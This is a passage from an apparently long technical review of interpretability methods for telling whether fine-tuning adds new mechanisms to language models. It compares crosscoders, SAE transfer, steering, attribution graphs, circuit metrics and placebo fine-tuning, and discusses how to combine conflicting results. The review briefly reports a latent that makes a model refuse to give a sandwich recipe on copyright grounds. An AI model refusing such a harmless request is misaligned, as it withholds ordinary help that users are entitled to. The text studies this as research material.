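The change of readout also separates the two. A probe on the base state recovers $x_2$ perfectly even though the base model ignores it, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses that information. Bangera and Gupta's probe results have the same limitation.

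Deshpande also found a smaller difference of this kind in GPT-2 Small. He trained three pairs of SAEs. In each pair, one SAE used the usual reconstruction loss and the other added a penalty for changes in refitted readouts. The penalty reduced those changes by 10.6% to 11.4% without raising the reconstruction error. When he inserted the penalized SAEs' reconstructions into the frozen model, its predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original than with the standard SAEs. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task that Makelov and colleagues also used, choosing the right name in sentences about two people.

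So when two reconstructions have equal error and similar sparsity, the one from which a new readout could learn more can still preserve less of what the existing network does. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and the loss in accuracy is modest.

### Readouts that depend on context

The toy model's readout is a fixed list of weights, so steering along $e_2$ after the change of readout always adds 2. In a transformer, later layers can use the same signal differently from one prompt to the next. Suppose the base model gave $e_2$ a weight of $+2$ in half of contexts and $-2$ in the other half. The average effect of steering would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the base model had no readout for $e_2$.

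Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much this happens in Gemma 2 2B. Using SAEs from the middle of the network, they removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They then checked whether these changes pointed in the same direction across contexts.

SAE latents almost never had a single consistent direction of effect. Among latents that help the model recall which country a city is in, 10,632 were active in enough contexts to analyse, and only 25 of these had a single direction. Between 14% and 36% had effects confined to a few directions, depending on the kind of SAE. For tasks such as copying a word from the prompt or looking up a label, the researchers could classify 80 of 239 selected latents, of which 74 had effects scattered over many directions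 and 3 had a single direction.

Latents with scattered effects can still be important. Removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on the lookup task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at about 94%. Hoang and colleagues point out that a latent that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different tokens each time. Their results come from one layer of one model, and most of the copying and lookup latents fitted none of their categories.

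This makes a null result from steering weaker evidence in a comparison between two models than in the toy model. The base model might respond to the direction only in contexts that the test prompts don't include, or its responses might cancel out on average. Scoring both models prompt by prompt on the same text would reveal responses that cancel out. Fine-tuning could also change only the contexts in which later layers respond to a signal. That would count here as a change of readout, even though the readout already existed.

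### Attribution graphs from different seeds

An attribution graph estimates how much a small change in each latent at one layer would change the latents at a later layer. It could in principle detect a change that reconstruction and norms both miss. In the toy model, the connection from $e_2$ to the output rises from 0 to 2 when the readout changes, though the state stays the same.

The connections also depend on the dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* examined five public pairs of SAEs with a fixed number of active latents. Removing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, but the standard graph assumes that the same latents stay active. In one pair from the small model Pythia-70M, the graph's predictions of how the next layer's latents would change had a median error of 74% of the true change. Recalculating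 which latents were active reduced the error to 12%.

Better predictions of the latents didn't lead to better predictions of behaviour. In a test that put the predicted latents back into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form, the recalculated version had about twice the error of the standard one, and more error than predicting no change. The latents that switch on and off exaggerate the change in the model's activation. Normally a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the test held the reconstruction error fixed.

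The study then compared graphs of the same model built from SAEs trained with different seeds. Combinations of all the second run's latents could reproduce 85% of the squared size of the first run's graph, but combinations of only the active ones could reproduce just 47%. Most of this drop came from leaving out latents just below the activity cutoff. Restoring the tenth of the inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%.

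Comparisons of graphs from separately trained SAEs need a seed baseline, as comparisons of latents do. Using the same dictionaries for both models avoids this problem, but a stale dictionary can distort the fine-tuned model's graph.

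## Which test should decide, and whether a combined criterion is coherent

Each test for a new mechanism detects some changes and misses others, so researchers with conflicting results have to choose between the tests or combine them. They could always trust causal tests, always trust representational ones, or choose a test to suit the study's purpose. They could also wait to trust any test until it has been tried on models with known changes.

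### The case for causal tests

A mechanism is something a model uses, and only an intervention can show that it does. In the toy model, steering detected the new readout, but SAE transfer and the relative decoder norm did not. A latent may also look exclusive to one model yet have no effect. For this reason, Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend a "screen-and-verify" workflow, in which a crosscoder supplies candidates, and steering and separate evaluations then confirm or reject them. Causal tests should therefore decide whether a latent matters for behaviour, but not whether it is new.

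But causal tests can also contradict one another. Du and colleagues first concluded that steering with the formatting latents amplified by reinforcement learning was useless or harmful. They had graded only lenient accuracy, which ignores formatting, and had steered too strongly. At a strength of 20, lenient accuracy fell from 27.5% to 0.8%. They reversed their conclusion after adding strict grading and lowering the strength to 10. In another example, ablating their arithmetic latents did a lot of damage, but activating those latents in the starting model recovered little of the gain.

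A rule that settles disagreements by causal tests would also have to specify the intervention, its strength, the recipient and the behaviour to measure. The behaviour is the hardest to specify, because researchers may not know what fine-tuning changed.

### The case for representational tests

Representational tests don't require researchers to choose a behaviour in advance. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a latent they had not been looking for, which controls refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting its direction stopped these refusals, while adding it made the model cite copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Researchers who started from a causal test would have found this latent only if they had already thought to test for copyright refusals.

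Du and colleagues come closest to letting a representational test decide, since they present their fixed dictionary as a way to detect genuinely new features. But they still rely on steering and repeated sampling to argue that the ability already existed.

The copyright example shows that representational tests are good at finding candidates, but researchers still have to judge the candidates. The results also depend on choices about text, layers and training. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's repeated runs, a broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party always appeared, but several narrower political latents appeared only in some runs. If researchers used a single run to decide what was new, the answer would partly depend on the random seed.

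### The case for letting the purpose decide

Researchers ask about new mechanisms for different reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sorts interpretability research into six orientations by goals, assumptions and trade-offs, and researchers could choose tests on the same basis.

To predict behaviour, researchers need to know when a signal is active in the fine-tuned model and what effect it has. Whether the base model had the same signal hardly matters for this purpose, so the most useful test is to intervene on the signal in the fine-tuned model, using new prompts.

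Someone who wants to remove a capability needs to know what the fine-tuned model depends on, which ablation can show. They also need to know whether the base model already had the capability, because if it did, reversing the fine-tuning won't remove it. A prompt with a few examples might still elicit it, as happened with grade-school math in the starting model that Du and colleagues studied.

Researchers auditing what training added need a comparison with the base model and a test that misses few new latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that in safety work, missing an important latent is worse than flagging a spurious one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 latents are new. One test finds 9 of them with 90 false alarms, and another finds 5 with 5 false alarms. An auditor who can check every flagged latent should prefer the first test, but a researcher estimating how many concepts training added should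 prefer the second, because it flags 10 latents, which matches the true number, while the first flags 99.

Researchers can choose which part of a mechanism to study and which errors to tolerate based on their purpose, but their purpose doesn't change the facts, such as whether base Llama's later layers respond to the backtracking direction. Two teams with different purposes may reasonably run different tests, but they shouldn't reach different conclusions about the same part of the same model.

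### Checks on artificial activations

The fourth position is that we should not rely on a test until it has worked on known changes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, make a similar argument about SAE design. They build artificial activations from known directions, so concepts correspond to directions by construction. They argue that an SAE design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work in a real language model. Success is weaker evidence, because concepts may not correspond to directions in real activations.

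Results on the benchmark give a reason to be careful with SAE transfer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on it and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, as an average cosine. Three of the trained SAEs explained between 88.9% and 89.7% of the variance, but their average cosines were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.64. SAEs with nearly identical reconstruction scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they recover the underlying concepts.

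Researchers can check the scoring method in the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses as controls SAEs with random weights, an SAE with shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect dictionary that returns the true directions and activations. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect dictionary first and the random and shuffled SAEs last. Tests for new mechanisms could use similar controls, but these studies use only one set of activations and no fine-tuning.

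Jiralerspong and Bricken's toy setup has two artificial models. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with 51 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. They randomly transformed the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. They then trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activations and averaged the results over five seeds.

Crosscoders with reserved latents found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. They usually also produced more false positives, some of which are unavoidable. If a dictionary of 2,048 latents reserves 5% for each model, it has 102 reserved latents for 51 exclusive concepts. Even if it finds all 51, the other 51 latents must duplicate those concepts, represent shared ones or capture noise.

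In every design, the crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, so an undertrained crosscoder would probably underestimate how many concepts are new. The toy model is a useful check on exclusivity labels for unrelated architectures, but it doesn't represent fine-tuning, where most directions barely change, and it includes no changes of trigger or readout.

In their abstract and introduction, Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark with known features, which would test more directly whether reinforcement learning can add new ones. But they don't describe the benchmark's design or report any results from it, so it doesn't yet validate their method.

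### A grammar with a known training history

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled what the base model had learned. They invented a grammar of 20 symbols in which each symbol can expand into certain strings, and those strings can contract back into the symbol. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on chains of single expansions and contractions. Then they used reinforcement learning to teach it to contract a long string to one symbol, rewarding only a correctly formatted answer that ended in the right symbol.

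Because the researchers know every rule, they can check each step the model writes. Suppose "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". A model that goes directly from "bae" to "a" has combined two contractions into a valid shortcut, which the paper calls a macro. The pretraining data contained only single contractions. Early in reinforcement learning, successful answers used mostly single contractions, but macros became more common than single contractions after about 12,500 iterations.

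The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The base model's success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per problem, so it may have been able to produce complete solutions very rarely. The comparison also depends on the limit of 256 tokens per answer. The hard problems are hard because solving them one contraction at a time would exceed that limit, so the base model's failures show that it lacks reliable shortcuts, but not that it can't contract the string.

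Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model supplies the ingredients and reinforcement learning builds the procedures. A control experiment supports this, since far fewer macros emerged later when pretraining included contractions about as often but less often in a row. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The model used a shortcut that neither the demonstrations nor the training problems had required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits.

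The study validates step-by-step checking as a way to detect new written procedures, and provides a known case for judging pass@k. Its evidence comes from written steps, so it doesn't show what internal tests such as a crosscoder or transplant would find. The trained model might have a new internal operation, or it might do two old contractions silently and write only the result. Running the internal tests on this model would be a good next step, because its training history is known.

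| Check | What researchers know in advance | Test it helps validate | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | True directions and activations | Whether reconstruction reflects recovered concepts | Any change between models |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken's toy model | Which concepts are exclusive | Exclusivity labels from crosscoders | Trigger, readout, fine-tuning |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar | Pretraining data and valid steps | Step-by-step checking and pass@k | Internal tests |
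| Du and colleagues' benchmark | Features, according to the announcement | None yet | Everything |

### Voting and priority rules

To see how combinations of the tests behave, we can apply them to the five changes in the toy model with two signals. SAE transfer returns "new" if the base dictionary fails to explain more than 5% of the variance. The relative norm returns "new" if any latent scores above 0.9. Steering returns "new" if a direction works in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model.

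A mechanism counts as new here if fine-tuning changed its representation, trigger or readout, and as inherited if only its strength changed. The moved representation is harder to classify, because its directions are new but every signal has the same trigger and effect as before. It is listed as inherited in the table. A cross marks a wrong result.

| Change | Correct result | Tests that return "new" | All must return "new" | Any one is enough | Majority |
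|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified signal | Inherited | None | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
| New readout | New | Steering | Inherited ✗ | New | Inherited ✗ |
| New trigger | New | Relative norm | Inherited ✗ | New | Inherited ✗ |
| New weak direction | New | Relative norm, steering | Inherited ✗ | New | New |
| Moved representation | Inherited | SAE transfer, steering | Inherited | New ✗ | New ✗ |

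Requiring all three tests to agree misses every new part, because no change in the toy model affects all three. Counting a part as new when at least one test flags it misclassifies only the move. But the toy model has no measurement error. If each test had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$. With thousands of latents, many would be wrongly flagged as new mechanisms.

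Majority voting is right in only two of the five cases. It works best when the tests measure the same thing and make independent errors. These tests measure different things, so two tests that can't detect a readout outvote the one that can.

Ranking the tests in a fixed order avoids that problem, but the result then depends on the order. Suppose we use steering whenever the direction has an effect in either model, and the relative norm otherwise. This order misclassifies only the move. If the relative norm comes first, it always gives a result, so the other tests are never used and the rule misses the new readout. If SAE transfer comes first, the rule classifies only the amplified signal correctly.

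### Reporting the parts separately

The last option is a profile, which reports separately whether the representation, trigger and readout are inherited or new, without combining them into one verdict. For the new readout, it would list the representation and trigger as inherited and the readout as new. For the amplified signal, it would list all three as inherited and report a change in strength.

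The tests in the table give a different pattern of results for each of the five changes, so in the toy model the pattern identifies the change exactly. Voting discards this information. For example, a relative norm of 1 could mean a new direction or a new trigger. If the base dictionary already contains the same direction, a new trigger is the better explanation.

A profile can still be wrong. Without further controls, it would list a new representation and a new readout for the move, but Zhou's rotation control would correct both entries. Tests can also conflict over a single part, as SAE transfer and the relative norm do for the weak new direction. The norm is more trustworthy in that case because weak signals barely affect the reconstruction score. A specific reason like this is easier to defend than a general ranking of tests. The patterns will be less clear in real models, where several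 changes happen at once and the measurements are noisy.

A complete profile needs more than two labels, because it must also record mechanisms that fine-tuning removes or weakens. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that training on the hardest problems suppressed more reasoning latents than training on easier ones, and suggests that such training overwrites existing mechanisms.

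### Three studies and an inconsistent majority

Combining studies can produce an incoherent result even if each study is consistent. Suppose a mechanism counts as inherited only if the base model has both the representation and the readout, and three studies examine the same behaviour in the same pair of models.

| | Base model has the representation | Base model has the readout | Mechanism is inherited |
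|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Study 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Study 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three studies support each premise, so a reviewer who counts the evidence for each premise separately will conclude that the mechanism is inherited, while one who counts the studies' conclusions will report two to one against inheritance. This conflict is known as the discursive dilemma.

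The second and third rows are realistic. Ward and colleagues found a backtracking representation in base Llama but no effect when they steered it, as in Study 2. Study 3 resembles one interpretation of Kassem and colleagues' baking experiment, in which the base model could act on an added direction that it might never produce itself.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a group judges at least two premises and their conjunction. No procedure can do all of the following:

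- accept any consistent judgments from the members;
- give every member equal weight;
- decide each proposition by the same rule, based only on the members' judgments of that proposition;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

Any coherent criterion for combining studies must therefore give up at least one of these. Letting the premises determine the conclusion gives up the third, because the group never votes on the conclusion. Letting one study or test override the others gives up equal weight. Accepting only unanimous judgments gives up completeness and would leave all three questions in this example open.

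A profile needs no overall verdict, so it can avoid this contradiction. But readers who then call the mechanism inherited whenever both entries say "inherited" are using the premise-based procedure, and most of the studies may have concluded the opposite.

The contradiction also depends on reducing each judgment to yes or no. If we treat the three studies as equally credible and average their judgments, the probability is 2/3 for the representation, 2/3 for the readout and 1/3 for both. These numbers are consistent because a study can support one part without the other. Multiplying the first two would give 4/9, but that wrongly assumes the parts are independent. Averaging still gives a careful study and a poor one equal weight, so it would be better to assess how strong the evidence from each experiment is.

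### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between tests is most convincing when the tests could have failed in different ways. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) developed this idea for personality tests and proposed measuring several traits by several methods. Different methods should agree about the same trait (convergent validity), and measurements of different traits should remain distinct even when they use the same method (discriminant validity).

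If an anxiety questionnaire and a friendliness questionnaire correlate more strongly with each other than either does with observers' ratings of the same trait, both may mostly measure how people answer questionnaires. In model diffing, the representation, trigger and readout could take the place of the traits, and dictionaries, transplants and probes could take the place of the questionnaires and ratings.

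SAE transfer and the relative norm both depend on sparse dictionaries, so they can share errors. Du and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the same activations and compared the directions that reinforcement learning amplified most. Two kinds that used a penalty and had thousands of active latents matched each other with an average cosine of 0.81. The sparser kinds matched each other at about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions, but matches between the two groups were close to chance. High agreement within the first group can reflect their shared method, so it is weak evidence that the directions are right.

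Researchers can cross-check the representation part of a profile because both dictionary methods and transplants can give evidence about it. Triggers and readouts are harder to cross-check because researchers rarely have a second method for either. Most evidence about triggers comes from comparing active latents, and most evidence about readouts comes from interventions.

### Three circuit metrics that prefer the worse circuit

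Even when three metrics agree, all three can be wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how researchers choose between circuits, which are sets of components and connections proposed to explain a behaviour. The usual procedure keeps a circuit's connections intact, replaces the signals on all other connections with zeros, averages or signals from other prompts, and measures how well the output matches the original model's.

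Geng and colleagues used four language-model tasks with published circuits and ten small models with known mechanisms. They swapped some of each circuit's components for others to create alternatives of the same size, and also collected circuits found by four automated methods. They scored every circuit with three faithfulness metrics: the KL divergence from the original output, the difference in scores between correct and incorrect answers, and the difference in their probabilities. On separate prompts, they measured $Q$, usually the share of the circuit's answers that match the original model's.

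For two circuits $B$ and $W$, a metric $F$ misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

For the automatically found circuits in the four language-model tasks, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%. KL divergence by itself was wrong in 18% of comparisons when the replacement values came from other prompts, 28% when they were averages and 41% when they were zeros, or about 29% overall. If each metric were wrong 29% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in only about 2.4% of comparisons. The errors evidently overlap, as expected when all three scores come from the same altered runs.

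Most of the shared errors are small. The preferred circuit did at least five percentage points worse on $Q$ in only 144 of the 1,354 cases, and one point is about one test prompt in 100. But some errors are large. In one of the small models with a known mechanism, replacing signals with zeros sometimes gave an edited circuit a better score than the known one. In those cases, the edited circuit did 61 points worse on average.

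Geng and colleagues attribute these failures to the replaced signals, which put the retained components in conditions they would not normally operate in. They chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This reversed the wrong preference in 96 pairs, and the result held on new prompts. Because they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, the result shows that some restoration usually works, not that a typical one does.

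$Q$ also uses signals from other prompts, so it doesn't measure the undisturbed circuit. Geng and colleagues add that a circuit can match a model's answers without using the same mechanism. Their result therefore concerns behaviour. It is directly relevant to hybrids of base and fine-tuned models because these also put components in unfamiliar conditions. Scoring one hybrid in three ways would provide much less evidence than three independent tests. Testing a second hybrid, built differently, would add more than another way of scoring the first.

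### A placebo for fine-tuning

A test also needs to report no relevant change when there is none. Comparing two identical copies of a model reveals only the most obvious false positives, because any fine-tuning changes some activations. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) suggest a better control, a placebo model given the same kind of training but without the feature that should cause the behaviour.

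They demonstrate it with Qwen2.5 0.5B, an instruction-tuned model. They trained one copy on harmful medical advice and another, the placebo, on correct medical advice, using the same training setup. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Training on harmful advice lowered that rate by 8.6 to 29 percentage points (95% interval), while training on correct advice did not clearly change it.

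The researchers then found that the original and harmful models' activations differed most at the third-to-last layer. Copying the original model's activations at that layer into the harmful model raised its rate of recommending urgent care by 11.8 points. Copying the harmful model's activations into the original model lowered its rate by 18.3 points, and copying the original model's activations into the placebo had no significant effect.

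This is good evidence that the difference matters for harmful advice and not only for medical text in general. It is weaker evidence about where the change happened, because a transplanted activation also carries the effects of earlier layers. Patching an early layer had no significant effect, but we would expect that if most of the relevant change happened in later layers.

The placebo is one of ten standards that Ciaperoni and colleagues propose for explaining changes between models. Others require comparable measurements, stability under rewording and retraining, causal tests, and a record of the data and settings behind each claim. Researchers would also have to report when a change first appeared during training and distinguish correlations from the results of interventions. These standards would prevent many of the ambiguities in the six cases, but they don't specify what to conclude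 if a localisation test and a causal test disagree.

### Profiles of the six cases

The profiles below use the same three parts for all six cases. "Unknown" means that researchers haven't tested the part or that their result has several plausible explanations. Most triggers are unknown because steering and transplants bypass them. The readout is unknown for the chat-only latents and refusal because the researchers intervened only in the chat model.

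| Case | Representation | Trigger | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking in the distilled Llama model | Inherited, at least when the base model reads the distilled model's text | Unknown | Probably new, though missing signals from earlier layers could also explain the result |
| Chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B | Inherited for most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 latents; new for some of the rest or active on new text | New for some latents; unknown for most | Unknown |
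| Refusal in Gemma 2 2B, described with base latents | Partly inherited; the rest unknown | Probably new, but the prompt formats differed | Unknown |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Inherited for answer formatting; unknown for the thirteen "emerging" latents | Formatting used more often; unknown for the thirteen | Inherited for the last step of formatting; unknown for the thirteen |
| Tool use after reinforcement learning | Unknown, because the crosscoder reserved the latent in advance | Unknown | Partly inherited for naming a tool; unknown for the call format |
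| Entity tracking after training on arithmetic | Probably inherited, with about 100 additional attention heads | Unknown | Inherited for turning a position into the name of an object |
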